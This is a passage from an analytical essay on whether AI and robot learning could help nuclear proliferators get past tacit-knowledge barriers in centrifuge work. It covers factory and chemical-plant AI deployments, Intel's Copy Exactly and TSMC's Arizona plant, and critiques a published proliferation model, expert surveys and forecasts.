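These robots learned under favorable conditions. Feedback was fast and clear, failures did little harm, and a person or machine could quickly set up the next attempt. Where robots learned mostly in simulation, the simulator also modeled the physics that determined the outcome. In general terms, centrifuge work meets these conditions less well.

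Feedback on a centrifuge can be clear but slow. A crash clearly shows that something went wrong, but the mistake may have happened much earlier, when someone made or assembled the parts, and some defects show only after a machine has run for a long time. The espresso robot had the same problem when it held the coffee holder badly, but its delay was seconds rather than weeks or longer. During the longer delay, many other things happen to the centrifuge, any of which might be to blame.

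Failed attempts could also destroy centrifuges. Humanoid's robots stop and pull back when they detect too much force, and Meng and colleagues' fingertip sensors helped cut the peak force on the pegs by 60%. Such measures can prevent damage from pushing too hard during the task, but not from a fault discovered later. If a robot needed as many attempts as Recap did for boxes, and every failure destroyed a machine, even a 10% failure rate would destroy about 190 machines. Natanz lost more than that in an ordinary year, but a new program would have fewer to lose, and it couldn't reset a destroyed machine for another attempt.

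Simulation would avoid these losses only if it included whatever makes real machines fail. The simulators in these experiments model parts pressing against each other, not a machine running at high speed for years. Experienced programs have records that could be used to check a better simulation, but keep those records secret. A newcomer might not know what to include. Iran's engineers would have had no reason to include the sweat from bare hands in a simulation before they found out about it.

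A robot would not have had that problem, because it does not sweat. Human technicians have to learn some things only to make up for having human bodies, and a machine could skip those lessons even if nobody knew they existed. It would presumably have problems of its own, which no experienced technician could warn anyone about.

Another obstacle is that someone must first define success, as people did in every one of these experiments. Guo and colleagues' robot had the part's intended final position, and Recap's human judges knew what a properly folded box looks like. A robot can learn from this kind of practice to put a part exactly where it belongs, but it cannot learn where that is or how good the result must be. A program with an incomplete design may be missing that information.

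Some handling and fitting tasks in any precision workshop give quick, clear results, so robots could presumably learn them. But robots would be most useful to an organization that already knows what good work looks like and could use them to replace scarce technicians or to expand. A newcomer would first have to work out what to teach them.

### Pooling and copying skill

Someone who expects robots to do better than this could point out that they do not have to learn one at a time. An apprentice learns from one person's mistakes, mostly their own, and takes the skill along when they leave. Robots can pool what they learn and then share the result. Amin and colleagues collected attempts from four robots in one of their experiments, and Humanoid plans to have every robot it sells contribute to the training of the rest. If a skill takes *N* attempts of length *t*, then *k* robots need only

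*N* × *t* / *k*

A hundred robots could therefore do in a day what takes one robot more than three months.

Pooling saves time, but it does not reduce the number of attempts. If 200 failures destroy 200 machines, the loss is the same whether one robot caused it or a hundred did. Pooling therefore helps most with tasks that thousands of robots already perform and in which failures do little damage, such as moving totes. Few robots work on centrifuges, and the organizations that own them have good reason not to share what they learn. A newcomer could still benefit indirectly, because general skill at handling parts may carry over. Humanoid found that a robot that had practiced only on water bottles also moved snack cans 40% faster, but small bags only 13% faster.

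The more serious challenge to the tacit-knowledge argument is that a robot's learned skill can be copied. Ma and colleagues have published their trained networks, so anyone with suitable equipment can download a skill that took a research project to develop. The file is a long list of numbers, and nobody can read the skill in it, just as a cyclist can't explain how to balance. People can still store the file, copy it and give it to a stranger. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition assumed that knowledge had to be put into words or symbols before it could be shared this way. A trained network records a bodily skill in symbols without anyone having to understand it.

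A stolen neural network could contain manual skill, which Khan's drawings did not. The file would still become useless if nobody could build or repair the robots it was trained for.

Copying the file exactly does not always reproduce the skill exactly. Humanoid has found that the same network can produce slightly different movements on different computer chips. A different gripper or sensor would presumably matter more. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, differences in the parts also mattered. Networks trained on one shape of hole succeeded about 71% of the time on other shapes, and a network trained on triangular holes succeeded only 33% of the time on L-shaped ones. A recipient would do best with the same robots and tools as the original owner and nearly the same parts, but a country that has to make its own parts may not have ones that similar.

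Someone also has to train the first robot. For centrifuges, this would probably have to be one of the few organizations that already have working machines. There would be nothing to copy unless one of them used learning robots for this work and then lost control of the files.

Like Khan's drawings, a copied network comes without an explanation of why it works. It may work well until the recipient has parts that differ slightly from those used to train it. Someone then has to retrain it, which takes practice on real parts and a reliable way to tell good work from bad.

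## AI and know-how in working factories and process plants

In a factory, several people usually share the job of telling good work from bad. An operator notices an odd reading, an engineer works out the cause, and a supervisor decides whether to stop the line. Much of this is what Collins calls collective knowledge, which tests of a single robot or chatbot barely measure. Factories and chemical plants that use AI provide some evidence about it, but nearly all the figures come from companies with a product or reputation to promote.

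### A robot on a car assembly line

In March 2026 the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi announced that it had tested humanoid robots in its electric-car factory. The robots picked nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them on a fixture, and the station then tightened them automatically. Xiaomi reported a success rate of 90.2% over three hours of autonomous work at the line's fastest pace, one cycle every 76 seconds. The company called the trial an "internship", and TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes it as careful and supervised.

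The task is hard because grooves inside each nut have to line up with a pin. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the pin's magnetic pull or small differences in grip could spoil the alignment. By July, after four more months of work, the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

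On a production line, these rates are easier to judge as the time between failures. If a cycle takes *c* seconds and succeeds with probability *p*, the average time between failures is

*c* / (1 − *p*)

| Who does the job | Success rate | Average time between failures at 76 seconds a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, March 2026 | 90.2% | 13 minutes |
| Robots, July 2026 | 98% | 63 minutes |
| Human workers | About 99% | About two hours |

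The July row assumes that the robots kept the same pace. humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that Xiaomi did not give the cycle time, the number of parts or how much the robots did unaided.

Going from 13 minutes to an hour in four months is fast progress and suggests that robots will soon match people at this job. But Xiaomi's engineers had already automated everything around the robot. The feeder presented the nuts, the fixture held them and the station tightened them. The factory also had workers who did the job well, so everyone knew what success looked like and how often to expect it. When Xiaomi moved the robots to two new jobs, sorting console panels and folding parts bins, they started at about 90% again.

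### Two valves in Yokkaichi

AI has controlled chemical plants for longer. At Yokkaichi in Japan, the chemical company JSR used a distillation column to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The column's automatic controls could not handle sudden changes in the surrounding temperature caused by rain or snow, so operators adjusted two valves by hand, day and night, judging from experience how far to open them.

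Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, describes automating this job in an 18-month project with JSR (Yokogawa 2022). Its engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used reinforcement learning to train an AI system in it to control the valves. They compared the system's decisions with past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Operators entered the AI's valve settings themselves before Yokogawa connected the system directly to the plant.

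The AI ran the valves for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. Staff monitored it but essentially did not need to intervene, and the product met its usual standards. After almost a year of testing, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level.

This counts against the claim that machines cannot acquire such skill easily. The AI took over a job that people had done by judgment, and nobody had to put that judgment into words. It also went beyond imitating the operators. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said it could work both valves at once, which a person cannot, and sometimes moved them in ways people would never think of. The staff were learning new know-how by watching it.

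But the project relied heavily on existing knowledge. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the learning method with Yokogawa, said the key was the reward function, the rule that scores the AI's actions, and that knowledge of process control had gone into it. The simulator relied on design information, and the checks on records from a plant that people had been running for years.

It is less clear how well the AI coped with changes to the plant. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both statements may be true, but the second weakens the evidence that the original model could cope with such changes.

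Other companies have since used AI for larger tasks. At a refinery in Kawasaki, an AI system has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, according to ENEOS (2024). It monitors 24 key factors, uses data from up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. ENEOS says the system is more stable and efficient than manual operation. The company and its partner, Preferred Networks, had been developing such systems since 2018 and first used one on a butadiene unit.

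At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents control the unit that removes acidic gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary results in which steam use fell by 10 to 15% and operators intervened much less often. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them one part of the unit at a time, leaving the plant's existing safety systems in place.

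### Who notices a fault and who decides

During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, nervous operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They could see that it was doing something unusual with the valves, but couldn't tell whether it was making a mistake. Deciding to leave it running took someone who knew the project and the plant and had the standing to make that decision. Leaving it on was fairly safe, because the staff could switch off the AI at any time and return to ordinary control.

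In some plants, AI helps people notice problems but leaves the response to them. TotalEnergies is testing a system at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, that warns operators about developing problems. It has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm would have sounded, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. The extra time is useful to operators who know how to respond. Judging the system would also require knowing how many of its warnings were false.

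The chemical company Evonik uses AI to recommend settings at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, and the operators make the final decision. Evonik says past operating data cover only a fraction of the conditions a plant could be in, and some of those conditions have never occurred. Its engineers therefore simulated more than a million operating scenarios, using physical models checked against the real plant, and trained the AI on the results. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after operators began using the recommendations in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

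Honeywell says the AI system it demonstrated in 2026 at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi helps less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). A new centrifuge program would want that kind of help, but so far the claim is a vendor's description of a proof of concept. A convincing test would compare novices using the system at an unfamiliar plant with veterans working without it.

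Several of these companies want AI because their experienced operators are retiring. If the AI then runs a unit for ten years, few people will remember how to run it by hand, and switching back to manual control will be less safe. The weapons laboratories had a similar problem with their computer codes when nuclear testing paused. A new plant that relied on AI from the start would never have had experienced operators to fall back on.

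### Copying a whole factory

Chip companies regularly develop a process in one plant and then have to transfer the know-how to other plants that will make the same chips. They usually measure the transfer's success by yield, the share of chips that work.

In the 1980s, Intel's factories performed worse every time the company transferred a new technology to them, and recovered only gradually. Intel (1998) called this dip the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve. In one generation of chips, a new factory took about a year to match the yields of the original. Engineers at each site had been making changes they thought were improvements, and some of these changes had unexpected effects. In one case, even the length of a cooling hose mattered a great deal.

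Intel's solution, which it called "Copy Exactly", was to duplicate everything that might affect the process, including the equipment, suppliers, plumbing and training methods. Engineers then compared the two sites at four levels:

1. The physical inputs to each machine, such as temperatures and gas flows.
2. The result of each step.
3. Test structures that combined several steps.
4. The finished chips.

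If something did not match, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because that might disturb something they were not measuring.

Many engineers disliked this policy because they had been trained to improve things. In a talk published as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel leader recalled that when he introduced the policy at a meeting, someone asked whether they would get to vote. He told the 21 people in the room that he had 22 votes, so they could not overrule him.

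Intel reported that the dip had disappeared and that new factories matched the original's yield from the start. Troubleshooting also became easier. When a subtle fault appeared in one of the copied processes, engineers had so few differences to check that they found the cause, a typing error, within a week.

Copy Exactly shows that an organization can transfer know-how without first working out what it consists of. Collins's cook forgets to mention that her oven runs hot, but the recipe still works for someone with an identical oven. Pakistan could not copy Khan's design this way, because it had incomplete drawings and no working plant to compare with.

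Intel did not consider its Copy Exactly! method suitable for developing a new process, because development requires changes. Companies that copy a plant may also still use experienced people. When the battery maker A123 Systems reproduced its South Korean operations in the United States, it brought in Korean engineers who knew the process, according to the encyclopedia entry *Copy Exactly!*.

### TSMC in Arizona

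The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was late starting production at its first advanced plant in Arizona, even though it owned the process, had working plants to copy and could buy from its usual suppliers. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that the company could not find enough skilled staff to install its advanced equipment, and that it pushed full production back from 2024 to 2025. Safety and management problems and a dispute with construction unions also contributed to the delay.

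TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. It had many to choose from, because 87% of its employees work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. A company without that reserve would have had to wait for its recruits to learn or hire experienced technicians from a competitor.

The plant did well once it was running. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan* reports that in October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said the plant's yield was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan. However, Wang and Kuo's *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands* reports that in January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said key metrics in Arizona were "approaching" the level of advanced manufacturing in Taiwan. The two statements probably refer to different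 measures or products, since the first puts Arizona ahead of Taiwan and the second puts it behind. Neither report gives the actual yields needed to confirm this.

The financial results also suggest that the transfer worked. The Arizona business made a profit of NT$17.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about four times as much as a year earlier, according to TrendForce. But production abroad costs more. TSMC said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected new overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3% at first and by 3 to 4% later.

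Arizona is therefore good evidence that a company can move a very demanding process across an ocean within a few years. It does little to show that documents alone are enough, because the same company supplied the documents, the equipment and the experienced people.

The plant also needs people to keep the process stable after the transfer. TSMC's job advertisement *YED* describes engineers in Arizona who look for the sources of defects, use statistics to detect process drift before it spoils chips, and work with the engineers responsible for each part of the line to fix the cause. AI could do much of the statistical work, but getting a colleague to accept that his equipment is the problem takes a different skill, which Hymans found missing in badly run weapons programs.

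### Why a first plant is harder

TSMC's experience also shows how much longer it takes to develop a process than to copy one. Wei told investors that developing a new chip technology, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". As head of the market leader, he has an interest in saying this, but TSMC's own schedule supports him. The company has the most experienced staff in the industry and still needs years to make a new process work.

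A program starting its first centrifuge plant would have to develop the process as well as run it. At Yokkaichi, engineers could check their simulator against a column that already worked. A newcomer can build a simulator too, but if its results don't match the plant's, the newcomer does not know whether the model is wrong or the machines are faulty. Yokogawa sells its learning method commercially, so the software is available, but it does not come with the design information, the operating records or the veterans who can judge the AI's decisions.

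Inconsistent parts could also make it harder for an AI system to learn. Intel treated its suppliers as part of what it had to copy, and required them to introduce their improvements in its development plant first. A secret program buying through middlemen may get parts from a different workshop each time, or get defective ones, as Iran said it did from Khan's network. Each change in parts could undo some of what the AI system had learned, or hide the effect of an improvement. A new team could easily blame its own technicians for a bad batch that an experienced team might recognize.

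These obstacles are smaller for simple machines, which several small teams developed in about two years without AI. A country with a large chemical industry would also have engineers who know how to stabilize a continuous process, even if they had never seen a centrifuge. Once a program has one working plant, it can copy that plant, train AI on its records and send experienced staff to the next site. The kind of AI now used in refineries would therefore help more with a second plant than with the first.

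## Models and expert judgments of AI's effect on proliferation

Evidence from laboratories and factories concerns particular tasks, so it does not show whether AI will lead more countries to build nuclear weapons or how many of them will get caught. Researchers have studied those questions by building a mathematical model, comparing AI to earlier technologies, and asking specialists.

### A race between hiding and detecting

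*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by the political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog, models a race between two groups of technologies. The first group, which includes AI, 3-D printing and simulation software, helps a country build a bomb in secret. The second helps outsiders notice, and includes satellites, environmental sampling and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases.

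Three quantities describe the race at a time *t*, counted in years from 2025:

- *P* is an index of the technologies that help proliferators. It starts at 20 and cannot exceed 120.
- *D* is an index of the technologies that help detectors. It starts at 50.
- *G* = *P* − *D* is the gap between them, which Allison and Herzog call the Relative Advantage Index. It starts at −30, so detectors begin well ahead.

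The points on these scales do not measure anything physical. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect the common view that detectors have the advantage today. They capped *P* because even excellent software cannot remove the limits on how much material a nuclear program can process.

They assume that *P* follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly and then leveling off, because companies improve AI all the time for commercial reasons. *D* rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. In the slowest scenario, *P* at first doubles about every three years:

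*P* = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−0.23*t*))

Detection rises to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. Proliferators therefore take the lead when *P* reaches 55:

1 + 5*e*^(−0.23*t*) = 120/55 ≈ 2.18

*e*^(−0.23*t*) ≈ 0.236

*t* ≈ 6.3 years

The second upgrade cuts their lead to about one point, but *P* keeps growing, and by year 10 they are about 21 points ahead.

The next step turns the gap into *q*, the chance that outsiders detect a secret attempt:

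*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(0.4*G*))

If the two sides are level, *q* is 55%. A ten-point lead for detectors raises it to 98%, and a ten-point lead for proliferators lowers it to 12%. *q* never falls below 10%, because monitoring always has some chance of success.

Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that countries begin secret attempts at a rate *λ* of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is then

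*R* = ∫ *λ*(1 − *q*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 10

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.9 and by the number of years in which proliferators are ahead gives nearly the same answer, because the chance of detection drops so sharply once they take the lead. In the slowest scenario they are ahead for 3.7 years, which gives 0.17.

| Scenario | Time for *P* to double at first | Proliferators take the lead after | Undetected attempts in ten years | With heavy investment in detection | With opportunism |
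|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

"Opportunism" means more countries try to proliferate once they see they are unlikely to be caught. Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise to up to four times its normal level as the proliferators' lead grows past about 40 points. This barely changes the result in the slowest scenario but more than triples it in the fastest. An average of 1.44 undetected attempts corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one.

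Heavy investment means three large improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6. In the slowest scenario, it almost eliminates the risk, but only because the calculation stops at ten years. By the same formula, proliferators would take the lead about four months after that. In the fastest scenario, the investment delays proliferators from taking the lead by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that quickly, governments would gain more from controlling AI itself and from giving countries fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

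### What the numbers depend on

Without opportunism, the result could not exceed 0.45 however good AI became, because the formula gives 0.45 even if proliferators lead for the whole decade. The three scenarios differ only in when the lead changes, which depends on the assumed growth rates.

Allison and Herzog based the slowest rate on the spread of technologies such as 3-D printing. They based the middle rate on the growth of computer chips and the 25 months between the releases of GPT-4 and o3, and the fastest on a finding that some AI abilities double every seven months. None of these measures how well a country can hide a nuclear program. Even within AI research, the rate depends heavily on what is measured. In *TasteVal*, the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments improved much faster than their final results. In the fastest scenario, proliferators would have overtaken detectors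 in about 2026, but nobody can measure either index, so no observation could show whether they did.

The model has no separate variable for tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog argue that AI may lower the barrier tacit knowledge poses, but this would only raise *P*, as would a better 3-D printer. *P* also combines building a weapon with hiding the work, but a robot that assembled centrifuges perfectly would make a program more productive without making its plant any harder to find.

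Another problem is that the assumed rate of attempts is based on the countries that least need AI to teach them about centrifuges. Allison and Herzog get 0.05 attempts a year by giving about ten technologically advanced countries a 0.5% chance each per year of starting a secret program. These countries already know how to produce nuclear material. To check the rate, Allison and Herzog take the four secret efforts discovered since 1991, leave out the two that began before then, and get about 0.06. The check is reasonable, but it misses undiscovered programs.

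The model also counts every undetected attempt as a success. The tacit-knowledge argument is mostly about programs that nobody stops but that take many years, and the length of a program does not enter the calculation. It would be easy to add. If outsiders have a chance *h* of discovering a program in any given year, a program lasting *L* years stays secret with probability

(1 − *h*)^*L*

Suppose *h* is 10%. A program that takes six years, as Pakistan's centrifuge program did, would have a 53% chance of staying secret, and one that takes two years would have an 81% chance. AI that supplied missing skill would then make programs quicker and so less likely to be caught. But using this version would require an estimate of how much time AI saves, and no good estimate exists.

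The published article is also inconsistent about the detection formula, which it prints with opposite signs in different places. Only the sign used above reproduces the published results. With the other sign, outsiders become more likely to detect a program as proliferators pull ahead, so the slowest scenario would be the most dangerous, at about 0.3 undetected attempts, and the fastest the safest, at about 0.05. The opportunism formula, with the printed settings, gives about 1.34 for the fastest scenario instead of the published 1.44.

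A third mistake affects the article's advice to raise the minimum chance of detection. The article states that an increase from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by its own formula the risk would fall by only about 6%.

Allison and Herzog call the model "a conceptual framework, not a forecast" in *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), an interactive version that lets users change the assumptions. The model illustrates well that if one side improves continuously and the other only after a crisis, waiting for the crisis can have serious consequences. The figure of 1.44 deserves much less weight, because it depends on a fourfold increase in attempts, which the researchers chose because it seemed plausible, without a historical precedent.

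### The case for small effects

Montgomery expects emerging technologies, including AI, to make little net difference to the spread of nuclear weapons. He extends his account of Khan's designs to any technology, dividing its spread into four stages: diffusion (getting access to it), adoption (putting it to use), integration (fitting it into an existing program) and stabilization (the response of other countries). The need for tacit knowledge and limits on absorptive capacity slow adoption, and mistakes are more likely and harder to diagnose when the technology is complex. In the last stage, other countries can turn to arms control or confidence-building measures.

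Montgomery therefore argues that analysts should look at a technology's final effect rather than how many countries acquire it. His main evidence is the Khan network, which he believes slowed its customers down. He also notes that governments tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's program and again after exposing Khan, and he expects them to react similarly to new technologies. He borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for this tendency of the system to correct itself.

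Montgomery applies this argument to 3-D printing. Printing centrifuge parts might help a country avoid sanctions, but operating the printers takes a lot of skill, and orders for specialized metal powders could alert intelligence agencies. A plant full of printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as any other centrifuge plant. Montgomery says heat probably helped outsiders find a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson.

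Montgomery says less about how AI might help proliferators. He mentions faster prototyping of centrifuge parts, and fake images or stories that could provide cover for a program. He mostly discusses AI as a tool for detection, where he sees promise but also failures. In one pilot study, a system that searched news articles missed known proliferation risks.

Montgomery treats tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity as limits on what a program can gain from any new technology. A 3-D printer, for example, needs skilled operators and does nothing to train them. But his case has a gap, because AI might supply some of the skill that a program lacks and so weaken one of these limits.

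Allison and Herzog reply that his argument draws on hardware, which spread slowly because it was complex and recipients lacked skill and strong institutions. They argue that general-purpose AI is already a commercial product almost everywhere, so most countries probably have people who know how to use it. No one needs to develop a special nuclear version, because companies already train their models in mathematics, coding and science to attract customers, and some of that ability carries over to weapons work. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts became the core of the country's military drone operations.

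The reply to Montgomery is convincing about access to AI, but less so about centrifuges. Ukraine's drone racers had already practiced the skill the army needed, whereas people who use AI to write software have not practiced assembling rotors. A country could therefore adopt AI easily and still struggle to adopt the centrifuge. To prevent that, AI would have to teach the manual work or do it through robots. The reply assumes that AI can automate the transfer of tacit knowledge but does not show how.

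AI would also leave some other limits on absorptive capacity in place. For example, a chatbot may help an engineer understand a failure, but it cannot make officials report failures when they are afraid to.

Both sides think that governments strengthen their defenses after a shock, but they disagree mainly about whether the response will come in time. Iraq's program had run for years before its discovery led to stricter inspections. A late response can still work if programs take ten or twenty years, as several have, but it would work less well if AI cut that to three or four. So Montgomery could be right about the long-run balance even if one or two countries built nuclear weapons before other governments reacted.

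### What nuclear specialists expect

Bajema and Zarka conducted the broadest survey of specialists, spending a year on interviews, a questionnaire and a workshop. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The specialists broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps most where expertise and resources already exist. They thought AI could help optimize and troubleshoot enrichment, but that scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit the benefit. They expected robots and 3-D printing to bring only incremental gains.

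The study's analysis of trends is less reassuring, suggesting that AI combined with robots and 3-D printing could help countries overcome tacit-knowledge barriers and finish their programs sooner. It also suggests that AI may help countries newly seeking nuclear weapons more than it helps established nuclear powers. The two findings are compatible if AI mainly helps newcomers with good engineers, because established powers would not need the help and a group of novices could not use it.

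These are opinions, and Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that there are few historical cases or datasets to base them on. They deliberately favored specialists who advise governments, and these specialists probably know more about weapons programs than about recent robotics. The report is dated September 2025, before most of the experiments in which robots learned to fit precise parts together. Its statement that AI cannot replicate the dexterity of experienced technicians is already too strong for some narrow tasks.

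But Bajema and Zarka did anticipate this, writing that the situation could change quickly if AI became better integrated with robots, including humanoid ones. They also named two obstacles that better robots would not remove. AI developers and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams, and staff may need new tacit knowledge to work with AI. The nervous operators at Yokkaichi had that second problem when they could not tell whether the AI was making a mistake.

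The AI industry considers nuclear risks easier to contain than biological or cyber ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that physical barriers and well-established security systems substantially reduce the danger, and that AI is more likely to accelerate existing threats than to create new ones. Lackner and Kara, writing for the Vienna Center, similarly expect AI to help attackers mainly with choosing a target and planning. Their agreement adds little evidence, because both documents came out of the same 2025 discussions, which the Forum funded.

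The discussions do not help settle the dispute between Montgomery and his critics, because they left out governments that enrich their own uranium. The Forum's members also have an interest in the conclusion that guards and fences matter more than the knowledge in their models. Lackner and Kara write that most of the responsibility for reducing the risks will fall on the nuclear security community. They do give a good reason, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose files are public.

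Herzog has since put more emphasis on the companies. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), he and his colleagues Shaw and Potter argue that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules, so their decisions about releasing models directly affect the risk from nuclear and other weapons. The three were among more than 100 experts who discussed AI and nuclear and biological weapons at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*. The center later published principles from the meeting. These are recommendations and do not include an estimate of how much AI helps a weapons program.

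### Forecasts of robot skill

Whether AI can replace technicians depends on robots, which most nuclear specialists do not study. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed how reliably, quickly and cheaply robots do various jobs and how well they adapt to new ones. It found that robots already deliver food, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote sites commercially. But for most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects, robots are still largely confined to the laboratory. The main exception is warehouse picking, where the task is simple and companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot.

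This review is better evidence than a forecast because it rests on what robots have done, but it describes only the present. A precision workshop, like a warehouse, is a controlled setting. If robots do well in warehouses because everything stays in its place, they might become useful in workshops before they do in kitchens. Long, varied sequences of steps, which Epoch AI identifies as a weakness, would be harder for them.

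Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will cost less than $20,000 by 2030. They pointed to falling prices in China and to progress in robots that learn from video and from their own practice. Cheap robots would make it easier to collect training data, and a government could buy them without attracting attention. But the question concerns price and versatility, so a robot that can tidy a house could satisfy it without being able to fit two precise parts together.

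Forecasts of AI's progress in software are more detailed, but they differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and 2037 among the public. Such tasks are much easier to define and score than manual skill, so forecasts of robot dexterity are probably even less certain.

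A more useful question for centrifuge work would be when a robot will be able to learn an unfamiliar assembly job while ruining only a few parts, and then complete it reliably from start to finish.
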